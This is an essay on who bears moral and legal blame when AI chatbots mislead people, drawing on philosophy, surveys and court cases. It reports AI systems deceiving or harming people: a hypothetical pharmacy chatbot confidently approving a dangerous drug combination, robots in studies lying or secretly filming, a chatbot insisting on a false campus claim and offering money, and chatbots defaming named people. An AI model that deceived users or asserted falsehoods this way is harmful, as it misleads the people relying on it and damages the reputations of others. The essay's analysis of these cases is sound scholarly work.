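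Present chatbots are probably not yet morally responsible for what they say. They respond to some reasons, but it is doubtful that they care about the people they advise, and criticism usually changes them only within a conversation or through retraining. Developers could plausibly build systems that keep commitments and learn from complaints over months or years, but establishing that such a system cared about anyone would be harder.

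Calling a chatbot "partly responsible" can mean that it meets some of the conditions for responsibility or that it bears some of the blame, and the first doesn't imply the second. A sleepwalker may steer round the furniture and answer when spoken to, but he isn't partly to blame for a vase he knocks over. A ten-year-old who breaks a window on purpose is partly to blame because he partly understands why he shouldn't. If the chatbot responds to reasons but can't care about the customer or take its actions as its own, it bears none of the blame for her injury, and its skill in discussing the mistake doesn't reduce anyone else's share.

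## Who is to blame when a machine misleads someone?

Even if the chatbot bears none of the blame for the customer's injury, the people behind it may not bear all of it. Nobody at the pharmacy or the developer decided to tell her that the two medicines were safe together, or even knew that she had asked, and none of them foresaw this answer. Some philosophers think that harms like hers can fall into a "responsibility gap", where blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for bearing it.

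### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term in its title. It begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for the things they make and use. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. More complicated machines come with an operating manual. By describing what the machine will do, the manufacturer gives the operator control over it, and therefore responsibility for it.

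This arrangement breaks down when a machine learns. Matthias imagines a lift in a tall office building that adjusts its own program to suit the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting on which a lot of money depends. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its settings since it left the factory, so nobody could have predicted this. Matthias's argument goes roughly as follows:

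1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is running, and if it uses a neural network, nobody can simply read those rules.
3. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control.
4. So nobody can justly bear responsibility for those actions.

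Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society will have to face the gap.

The pharmacy's chatbot fits only part of this description. Unlike the lift, which changes from week to week, its model stays the same from one customer to the next. But nobody can consult a list of rules to find out what it will say about painkillers, or try every question in advance.

The pharmacy can predict how often its chatbot will be wrong. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, because a statistic about most lifts doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake. Suppose the pharmacy knows that its chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 questions about blood thinners, and customers ask 20,000 such questions a year. It should expect about 20 dangerous answers a year, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 500 million. Matthias is right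 that the statistic can't tell the pharmacy which customers will get those answers, but that is a poor excuse.

People can also influence which mistakes a machine makes. One of Matthias's examples is a system that detects lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. The developer of a medical chatbot can similarly train it to answer "ask a pharmacist first" when the right answer is uncertain. If that advice is unnecessary, the customer has a sore back for another hour, which is much less harmful than internal bleeding.

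Matthias considers having a human expert check every diagnosis, but rejects the idea because the cancer system is meant for places that have no expert. A pharmacy does have an expert, the pharmacist, and could have sent him every question about blood thinners.

Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers, but he calls this "a different point". Yet this is most of the customer's complaint. She objects that people gave her a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would sometimes give answers like the one she got. She has little reason to care whether anyone could have predicted that particular answer.

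### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extends the argument to a harder hypothetical case, in which an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the aircraft itself.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks the buyers accepted responsibility by using it anyway. If the aircraft makes its own decisions, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

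The officer is in a similar position. If the aircraft is merely unpredictable, she is responsible for its mistakes, as she would be for an artillery shell that lands off target. But if it chooses its own targets, she would be taking the blame for a choice she didn't make. Sparrow thinks the aircraft itself could be responsible only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be responsible for what they do. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

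The argument depends on the aircraft having aims of its own, and Sparrow says that the weapons of his time were more like artillery. As far as anyone has shown, present chatbots also lack aims of their own. The pharmacy is therefore more like the officer who fires a shell, who cannot avoid blame by claiming that no one is responsible.

Sparrow also mentions a case much closer to advice, in which a fighter pilot relies on a computer that marks other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the computer is wrong and he shoots down a friendly aircraft, it isn't clear that we can blame him. The customer, like the pilot, acted on false information. She chose to swallow the tablets, but she did so because of what the chatbot had told her, and the pharmacy had invited her to ask it.

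### Does the gap exist, and would it matter?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who think they exist but aren't very worrying, and those who think they exist and are worrying. Daniel Tigard, in the first group, rejects two responses to the supposed gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Pessimists want to stop using AI systems and optimists want to bridge the gap, but Tigard denies that technology has opened one. He thinks our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

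Our existing practices of blame are probably flexible enough to cover machines that mislead. If a pharmacy's AI system misleads a customer, the customer can demand an explanation from the pharmacy, and the pharmacy can demand one from the developer, without a new kind of morality. But this flexibility doesn't show that anyone deserves the blame they get, since people can also adapt by blaming whoever is convenient.

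Peter Königs is in the second group. He accepts that there may be gaps, where nobody is to blame for what a machine does, but only when the harm isn't due to anyone's carelessness or malice. He argues that a careless developer is still to blame, however independent the machine is, so these gaps shouldn't lead developers to take less care.

Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025) that the idea of a responsibility gap that troubles nobody is as incoherent as that of a calamity that bothers nobody. He reasons that being able to hold people responsible is good because it deters them from doing harm, so being unable to do so must be bad. He adds that nobody can foresee what a truly autonomous robot will do, so it is no use asking its engineers to be more careful once they have released it.

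The first argument relies too heavily on one word. If lightning kills a walker, nobody is to blame, and it would be odd to wish that somebody were. Whether it is bad to have nobody to blame depends on whether somebody should have acted differently, and in Königs's cases nobody should have. Champagne's second argument is stronger, but it concerns robots that make their own moral laws, and he says nobody has built one. The developer of a chatbot can still test, correct and withdraw it after release.

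Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator might be glad to let a machine decide and be spared the burden of the choice. But the painkiller question isn't tragic, because it has a right answer, and giving that answer wouldn't have wronged anyone.

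### Too many people to ask

A more practical difficulty is that many people contributed to the answer. Engineers designed the model, contractors graded its answers, someone at the pharmacy wrote its instructions, and another company may have supplied the database of drug interactions. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein (2025) argue that language models worsen an old problem in business ethics, the "problem of many hands", in which it is hard to say who is responsible for what because many people in many organisations contributed to the outcome.

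A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that so many people help to build an AI system that no single person can be accountable for what it does, and that they can't be accountable as a group either, because only the machine connects them. This may be true of contractors who have never met, but it is much less convincing for a company, where people share managers, procedures and a purpose, and where somebody decides when a product is ready to sell.

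Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real problem is an abundance of responsibility. In one of his examples, Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability rather than blame. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right.

He supports this with Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if all he can say is that he did his best.

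Kiener describes a car crash with two causes. Carol's software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Without either one, the car would not have crashed. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, though whoever contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer.

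Both the pharmacy and the developer could easily have contributed to the wrong answer about the painkiller. Suppose the model would have written, "Yes, for most people, but not if you take a blood thinner," but the pharmacy had told it to keep answers short, so it wrote, "Yes." The customer would have seen the warning if the pharmacy hadn't given that instruction, or if the developer's model had kept the warning when shortening its answer. On Kiener's view, the customer can ask both companies to explain themselves.

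But 30 people could each explain that they did their best, and the customer would still not know what had gone wrong. She should be able to start with the pharmacy, because it invited her question, and leave it to find out the rest. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) examines how philosophers have defined these gaps and concludes that the concept should be split in two. It certainly matters to the customer whether nobody is to blame, or somebody is and she can't find out who. The pharmacy has the record of her conversation and the developer has its test results, but she has neither.

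One remedy is to choose in advance who will answer for the machine. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever a military robot does. The pharmacy's chief pharmacist could do the same for the chatbot. The customer would then have somebody to write to, and the pharmacist would have a good reason to look into the chatbot before signing. Signing would make him answerable, and perhaps willing to pay, but it wouldn't make him guilty of carelessness if he had taken proper care.

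Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024) point out that people often don't understand or fully control their own behaviour, and we hold them responsible anyway. They worry instead about unequal vulnerability. A pharmacist who gives bad advice has to face the customer when she comes back, and her anger can hurt him and make him more careful. A chatbot's bad advice can injure her too, but nothing she says can hurt the chatbot, and the people who run it may never hear from her. This explains why she might feel that something is missing even if she knows which company was at fault. It also suggests that complaints should reach someone who can feel ashamed of the mistake and has the power to correct it.

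### Three versions of the pharmacy case

How much blame each party deserves depends mostly on what they could foresee and control. Here are three ways the wrong answer might have reached the customer:

| | Developer | Pharmacy | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knew of the fault | Knew that 1 in 100 answers about blood thinners was dangerous, and could have fixed this or told the pharmacy | Tried 200 such questions and found no errors, and could have tried more | Saw only a confident yes |
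| The pharmacy switched off a warning | Supplied the warning and explained its purpose, and could have made it permanent | Knew what the warning was for, and could have left it on | Saw only a confident yes |
| The customer ignored a warning | Supplied the warning | Left it on | Read that she should ask a pharmacist before taking both, and could have done so |

In the first version, the developer is mainly to blame. It couldn't have predicted the answer this customer got, but it knew that some customers would get similar ones, and it didn't tell the pharmacy. If it had, Sparrow's point about disclosure would apply, and most of the blame would pass to the pharmacy for going ahead. A general notice that the model can make mistakes wouldn't have been enough, because the pharmacy needed to know which mistakes.

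The pharmacy may also deserve a little of the blame. If 1 answer in 100 is dangerous, the chance that 200 test questions will all get safe answers is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, so the pharmacy was rather unlucky. But with 500 questions, the chance would have been less than 1%, and 300 more questions isn't much to ask when a mistake could kill someone.

In the second version, the pharmacy is mainly to blame. Suppose it switched off the warning because customers who saw it bought fewer painkillers. It knew what could happen and could have prevented it with no effort. The developer is also at fault if it knew that half of the pharmacies using its model switched the warning off, because it should then have removed the switch.

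In the third version, the customer has much less to complain about, because she understood the risk and could easily have walked to the counter. But she may reasonably ask why the pharmacy's page gave her a yes and a warning at the same time. Much also depends on the warning. Suppose it was only a line in small type saying that answers may contain errors, repeated under every answer, including the one about opening hours. People soon stop noticing a line like that, and ignoring it is hardly reckless. A pharmacist who says "Yes, you can take both" can't escape blame by pointing to a sign that says staff sometimes make mistakes.

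Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%, though courts may have to divide compensation into shares that do. If the pharmacy carelessly chose the chatbot and the customer carelessly ignored the warning, her carelessness doesn't make the pharmacy any less to blame.

Finally, everyone may have taken proper care. The developer tested the model thoroughly, the pharmacy sent doubtful questions to its staff, the customer mentioned her blood thinner, and the chatbot made a kind of mistake that it makes less often than pharmacists do. In that case nobody is to blame, which is the kind of gap Königs has in mind, and it is no more mysterious than the case of the lorry driver. The customer can still expect the pharmacy to explain what happened and to warn anyone else who got the same answer.

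### Blaming the nearest person

Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision and protects the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who had little control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident and protect the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They received much of the blame, although other people had designed a system that left them little practice at flying manually.

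Suppose the pharmacy's head office asks one pharmacist to review the chatbot's answers. He gets 1,500 in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds for each. He approves "Yes, you can take both" along with the rest. After the customer complains, the company announces that a qualified pharmacist reviewed the answer and that it has disciplined him.

He missed the mistake, and perhaps he should have objected to the workload. But he couldn't do the job properly in 19 seconds, and the managers who gave him the job could have worked that out. They had more control than he did, so they deserve more of the blame. Sparrow saw the same danger for his officer, who might be punished for a decision she couldn't control.

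A web manager who switches off a warning because his bosses told him to raise sales is in a similar position, though he has less of an excuse because he could have left it on. The customer can become a crumple zone too, since either company can easily say she should have checked. That response is least fair when the companies have done the most to make checking seem unnecessary.

### Whom do people blame?

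Philosophers who doubt that a robot can lie or be to blame may be in a minority. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asked people in the United States about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he says that she isn't in the hotel. She is in her office in half of the stories, but in the other half she has just gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what he says is true by accident, like Pablo Ibbieta's answer in Sartre's story.

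Kneer recruited 399 people and analysed the answers of 333:

| Share who said that Ken lied | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| His statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| His statement was true by accident | 75% | 64% |

The difference between 75% and 64% wasn't statistically significant. It might still be real, since only 143 people read those stories, and people were significantly more willing to say that the human intended to deceive when his statement was accidentally true. Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7. They blamed him less when his statement was true, but whether he was a human or a robot made no significant difference.

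Kneer's story describes what Ken "knows" and "thinks", even when Ken is a robot. So participants didn't have to decide whether a robot can believe anything, which is the main thing philosophers disagree about. They did have to decide whether the robot intended to deceive the guest, and most said it did. Kneer also asked them to rate only Ken's blame, so anyone who thought the hotel or the robot's manufacturer was at fault couldn't say so, except perhaps by giving Ken a low rating.

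People sometimes judge robots and humans differently. Kneer cites experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person for the good of four.

Andres Rosero and colleagues did ask about other people's responsibility, in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024). As Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, reports, each of their 498 participants read one of three stories:

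- A robot looking after a woman with Alzheimer's disease tells her that her late husband will be home soon.
- A robot cleaning a house is secretly filming, and a visitor doesn't know.
- A robot in a shop falsely complains that moving furniture hurts, so a person asks someone else to take over.

Participants disapproved most of the secret filming, and most of them said nothing could justify it. They disapproved less of the robot that pretended to be in pain, though about half of those who read that story thought the pretence unjustifiable. They were most accepting of the lie about the husband, because it spared the woman pain. When participants found a deception unacceptable, especially the secret filming, they tended to blame the robot's developers or owners.

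The two experiments are compatible. People may be willing to blame a robot when asked about the robot, and its developers when asked who else was responsible. The stories also differ. A robot can't fit itself with a hidden camera, so some person obviously made that decision, whereas Kneer's Ken seems to decide for himself what to tell the guest.

Neither experiment was about advice, and missing a hotel manager is much less serious than internal bleeding. Kneer also published his results before most people had talked to a chatbot like the pharmacy's. A better test would describe all three versions of the pharmacy case and let participants blame the developer, the pharmacy, the customer, the chatbot or nobody.

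### Can so many people be wrong about robots?

Kneer thinks that people judge robots using their everyday ideas about minds rather than demanding philosophical theories, so his results are important for predicting what people will do. If 92% of people call a robot's false statement a lie, a hotel that uses such a robot should expect guests to complain that they were lied to.

Whether blame is fitting depends partly on what its target is like. In the seventeenth century, whole villages agreed that their neighbours had used witchcraft to ruin the harvest, but this didn't make the neighbours guilty. People who blame a robot because they think it intended to deceive them make a similar mistake if it is incapable of intending anything.

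Some philosophers would give people's reactions more weight. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that much of the dispute about responsibility gaps is an older dispute about how important reactions like resentment are to responsibility. If being responsible is largely a matter of being resented, people who come to resent robots may be changing what counts as responsible. Yet even in P. F. Strawson's account, resentment depends on the facts and usually fades when people learn that the other person had an excuse. It would therefore be more informative to know whether people still blame a chatbot once they understand how it produces its answers.

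Blaming machines can also lead us to blame people too little. Kneer worries that this will happen with people who use robots to deceive others, for example in marketing or politics. He reports that he and Michael Stuart found this effect in other experiments.

John Danaher described a related danger in 2016. When someone gets hurt, people want to see a wrongdoer punished, but a robot isn't a fitting target, and perhaps nobody else is either. He called this mismatch a "retribution gap". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists him among several writers who have discussed the objection that there may be no one to punish for what a military robot does. The desire to punish remains even without a proper target, so people may turn on someone who doesn't deserve it, such as the pharmacist who had 19 seconds for each answer.

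If Kneer's participants are typical, people may also blame the chatbot, which would benefit the pharmacy. The pharmacy could announce that its chatbot had made a terrible mistake and had been shut down for good, and the customer might feel that justice had been done. But if the real cause was a manager who switched off the warning, he could switch it off in the next chatbot too.

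## Who is legally answerable for a chatbot's false statements?

A customer misled by a chatbot has to seek compensation from a person or an organisation, because the chatbot has no money and is not a legal person. The court therefore has to decide early on whose statement the wrong answer was. If it was nobody's, some legal claims about false statements fail whether or not anyone was careless. Few courts have faced this question about a chatbot, and the two best-known decisions seem at first to contradict each other.

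### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers cheaper fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the lower fare by sending a form within 90 days of the ticket's date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept claims after the journey. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

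British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reasons for this position. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

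The airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a separate person. In an exchange between lawyers that included Enman-Beech (2024), Matthew Hoyle pointed out that the airline had given the chatbot "apparent authority" by putting it on the website to answer customers. A business that lets someone appear to speak for it usually can't disown what they say, and an employee typing in a live chat would have bound the airline in the same way.

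Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages seem to be $20 too low because Rivers made two addition errors. He put the total cost of the tickets at $1,630.36, but the two prices, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36. He also added up one of the reduced fares $10 too high.

The case did not settle the law, though people often cite it as if it had. It was a small claim in which Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* describes it as apparently the only authority directly on the point, and notes that Rivers cited no earlier case for finding that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care. The airline told Rivers nothing about how the chatbot worked, so his decision doesn't depend on anything peculiar to language models.

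### A promise of ¥100,000

In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot application about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. According to the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026), he corrected it, but it kept stating that the campus existed and offered to pay him ¥100,000 if it was wrong. It corrected the error only when he showed it information from the university's website. It then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he did, asking for ¥9,999.

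The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Mondaq dates the ruling to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates it to December 2025 and cites a court announcement on 29 December.

Liang argued that the company behind the application had to keep the promise. The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding declaration, because Chinese law allows only people and organisations to do so. It also held that the promise wasn't the company's own, because the application wasn't its agent, representative or messenger, and nothing suggested that the company had set it up to offer compensation. The court added that Liang couldn't reasonably have relied on the promise, given how unpredictable such output is.

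He also argued that the false information had wronged him. The court treated the application as a service rather than a product, so he had to show that the company was at fault. The court found no fault because the company had used the usual technical measures to improve accuracy and had warned users on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the screen where they read the answers.

### Why Moffatt won and Liang lost

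Air Canada used its chatbot to tell customers about its own fares. The Chinese company ran a general-purpose application, and Liang asked it about another institution's campuses. If the university had put a chatbot on its own admissions page and the chatbot had invented a campus, the university would have been in much the same position as Air Canada. If Moffatt had asked a general-purpose chatbot about the airline's fares, the answer wouldn't have come from the airline.

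This doesn't fully explain the promise, since the money on offer was the company's own, and a company knows best what it is willing to pay. But people don't expect a company to offer them ¥100,000 in the middle of an argument about a campus, whereas they do expect a shop to handle refunds through its customer service page. If a shop's chatbot offered a customer a 10% refund there, she would have a much better case than Liang had, and the Hangzhou court limited its finding to the circumstances of his case.

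The two men also asked for different things. Moffatt claimed that he had believed a false statement and lost money as a result, so he didn't need to show that the airline had promised him anything. If the chatbot had given him the right information, he could presumably have asked for the lower fare before he flew. Liang wanted the company to honour a promise, or else to compensate him for being misled, but he had spotted the mistake himself and lost nothing. He would probably have failed under the Canadian rules too.

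Warnings helped the Chinese company, but Rivers had hardly any to consider. Air Canada said its contract with passengers protected it but never produced the relevant terms. The link to the correct page wasn't a warning that the chatbot might be wrong. So *Moffatt* doesn't show what would have happened if the airline had put a clear notice beside the answer.

The Hangzhou ruling offers little reassurance to a pharmacy. According to CTILS, the court held that questions involving personal safety call for conspicuous warnings at the right time and place, and that services in fields such as healthcare must meet higher technical standards.

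### When a business speaks through its chatbot

The fullest account of how English courts might deal with these cases is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce is a group of judges, lawyers and others, led by the legal industry and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, who is one of the most senior judges in England and Wales. It consulted on a draft in January and February 2026 and published the final version on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

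The statement doesn't bind any court, but judges may well follow it. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, though he isn't neutral, since he belonged to the expert group that advised on this one. He also lists what the Taskforce left out, including how contracts are formed with AI, so the statement doesn't cover whether a promise like the one to Liang would bind a company in England.

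The Taskforce first asks who made the false statement. It thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's output as a business's own statement if the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives the example of a business that puts a chatbot on its website, implying that it has authorised what customers find there. A business can also adopt a statement after the chatbot produces it, or represent that the chatbot's statements are true. But someone who merely passes on output as AI-generated, and has no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

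The pharmacy would almost certainly count as the speaker on this test, much as it did on the philosophical account of proxy assertion, but the company that made the model probably wouldn't. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce considers it unlikely that a developer makes a statement to the users of somebody else's chatbot. A developer that runs its own chatbot can protect itself to some extent by clearly labelling the output as AI-generated and saying that it doesn't review the answers. It may still imply something about the tool in general, such as that the tool has been properly tested.

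No English court has confirmed any of this. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. In *When chatbots mislead*, Young (2026) sees a deeper difficulty: the law of misrepresentation assumes human intention and agency. A business can authorise answers it hasn't read, so the difficulty is smaller when a court only has to decide who the speaker was than when it has to decide what the speaker knew or believed.

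### Negligent misstatement

In *Moffatt*, Rivers listed what someone has to prove in a claim for negligent misrepresentation. English lawyers usually call the claim negligent misstatement, and its elements are similar:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. The defendant made it negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
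5. The claimant suffered a loss as a result.

The duty of care rests on an idea similar to the assurance view of testimony. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and asked the client's bank through its own. The bank gave a favourable reference, but the client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care even without a contract, if they voluntarily take responsibility for it and know that the other person will rely on it. The agency still lost because the bank had disclaimed responsibility for the reference, which matters here because many chatbots carry disclaimers too. A pharmacy that invites customers to ask its chatbot about medicines seems to take on this kind of responsibility.

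Carelessness is harder to find. If a pharmacist gives a wrong answer from memory, a court can ask what he should have done before he spoke, but when a chatbot gives the same answer, no person acts between the question and the reply. The Taskforce therefore suggests looking for carelessness in the human decisions that allowed the answer, such as how to design, test and deploy the system.

Suppose two pharmacies use the same model, and each chatbot wrongly tells a customer on a blood thinner that she can take a certain painkiller. One pharmacy tested its chatbot on hundreds of questions about blood thinners before launch and had it send doubtful ones to a pharmacist. The other launched its chatbot without testing it on any. Only the second pharmacy has clearly been careless.

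This approach fits what people can control, but it makes the claim harder to prove, because only the companies have the test results. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that a court could draw inferences in the claimant's favour if a company's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. The Taskforce was discussing how to prove what caused a harm, but the same reasoning could help her prove carelessness.

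Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, mainly because it couldn't explain why customers should trust one page more than the other. He didn't look into the chatbot's design or testing. This reasoning comes close to making the airline liable for any false statement on its website, however careful it had been. An airline that produced evidence of thorough testing might well do better before an English judge.

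English law is sometimes stricter. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, if a business's false statement leads someone into a contract with that business, it has to compensate them unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. Nobody at Air Canada had read what the chatbot told Moffatt about refunds, let alone believed it, so it isn't clear how a company in that position could prove belief. A court might ask instead whether the company reasonably believed that its chatbot was reliable, but the Act, which was written for speakers who know what they have said, requires belief in the statement itself.

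Reliance raises fewer problems. A customer who doubts an answer, checks it and finds the mistake hasn't relied on it, so she has no claim for negligent misstatement. A court might also think it unreasonable to stake a large sum on one reply from a general-purpose chatbot, but it is much less likely to think it unreasonable to rely on an airline's statement of its own refund policy.

### Deceit

Deceit is the legal claim closest to an accusation of lying. The claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement without believing it and intended the claimant to act on it, and that the claimant did act on it and suffered a loss. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), directors of a tram company told investors that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent. The House of Lords held that this wasn't fraud, because the directors honestly believed what they said, even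 if they had no good grounds for it. It also held that making a false statement without caring whether it is true is fraud.

The pharmacist who answers without checking or caring could therefore be liable for deceit, even though he isn't lying on the traditional philosophical definition.

Deceit requires a state of mind that a chatbot can't have, so a court has to find it in a person. According to the Taskforce, as quoted by Enyo Law, the developer or user must have intended the false output, or been "reckless about whether it was true or false", and must have intended someone to believe it. No one needs to have read the particular answer. A&O Shearman says it can be enough that people were sufficiently involved in setting the system's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it.

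Suppose a manager at the pharmacy knows about the bleeding risk and instructs the chatbot to tell everyone that the shop's painkiller is safe with any other medicine. He has probably committed deceit against a customer he has never heard of. If he only told it to recommend the painkiller whenever it could, and believed the painkiller was safe, he has not committed deceit, though he may have been careless.

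The difficult case is a manager who learns that the chatbot sometimes gives false answers about blood thinners and leaves it running because it sells painkillers. He could say that he expected 999 of every 1,000 answers to be true. A newspaper editor also expects a few mistakes in every issue, and nobody calls that fraud. But the editor would correct a mistake if she could identify it, while the manager knows which subject the errors are about and does nothing. If half the answers on that subject were false, he could hardly claim an honest belief in them. It isn't clear what error rate between one in 1,000 and one in two would make him reckless.

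Knowledge and intention can also be split between people. An engineer at the developer may know that the model gives wrong answers about blood thinners, while the pharmacy's staff want customers to act on its answers but don't know about the fault. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an English court refused to find fraud by combining a house owner's knowledge with the statements of his innocent agent. A court that took the same view here would look for one person who both lacked belief in the answers and intended customers to rely on them.

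### When the false statement is about someone else

A chatbot's defamatory statement usually harms someone other than the user who asked the question. If a chatbot tells a user that a named man is a thief, the man loses his reputation even though he relied on nobody. *AI liability in defamation Part II* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) explains that in England he must show that the statement refers to him, reached a third party, and has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to his reputation. Truth is a defence, so the publisher has to prove it.

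A person suing for defamation must also identify who published the statement. In its draft, the Taskforce distinguished people who create defamatory material from people who merely pass it on, but it was unsure where the maker of an autonomous system belonged. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce now asks whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is more likely to have done so if its staff review the output first, or if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

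This seems to give companies a reason not to check, since a company whose editor reads every article is clearly a publisher, while one that reads nothing may be able to deny it. But not checking is also risky. Whittaker notes that several common defences aren't available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed. For example, one defence to defamation requires the publisher to have reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest, which is impossible if nobody there knew the article existed.

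UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) found that no UK court had yet ruled on defamation by an AI system, but there was more activity in the United States. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit over gun laws. ChatGPT told him the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl soon established that the claim was false and didn't publish it.

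A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he gave it, OpenAI warned users about errors, and he had the real documents to compare. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had fallen below a reasonable standard of care. Walters argued in effect that releasing a system known to make such mistakes was careless, but accepting this would have made OpenAI liable however much care it took. Finally, the court found that Walters had suffered no damage he could recover for.

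Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a similar claim would also be hard to win in England, because it is hard to show serious harm when the only reader didn't believe the statement. *Walters* is therefore a weak guide to cases where readers do believe the statement. It also doesn't show that a warning always protects a developer, because Riehl, the only reader, had much better reasons than the warning to doubt what he read.

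The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Meta settled that August. In October he sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its models had generated claims that he had committed serious crimes, including sexual assault, and that he had repeatedly told the company about them. Google asked the court to dismiss the case in November, arguing, among other things, that he hadn't identified anyone the outputs had misled.

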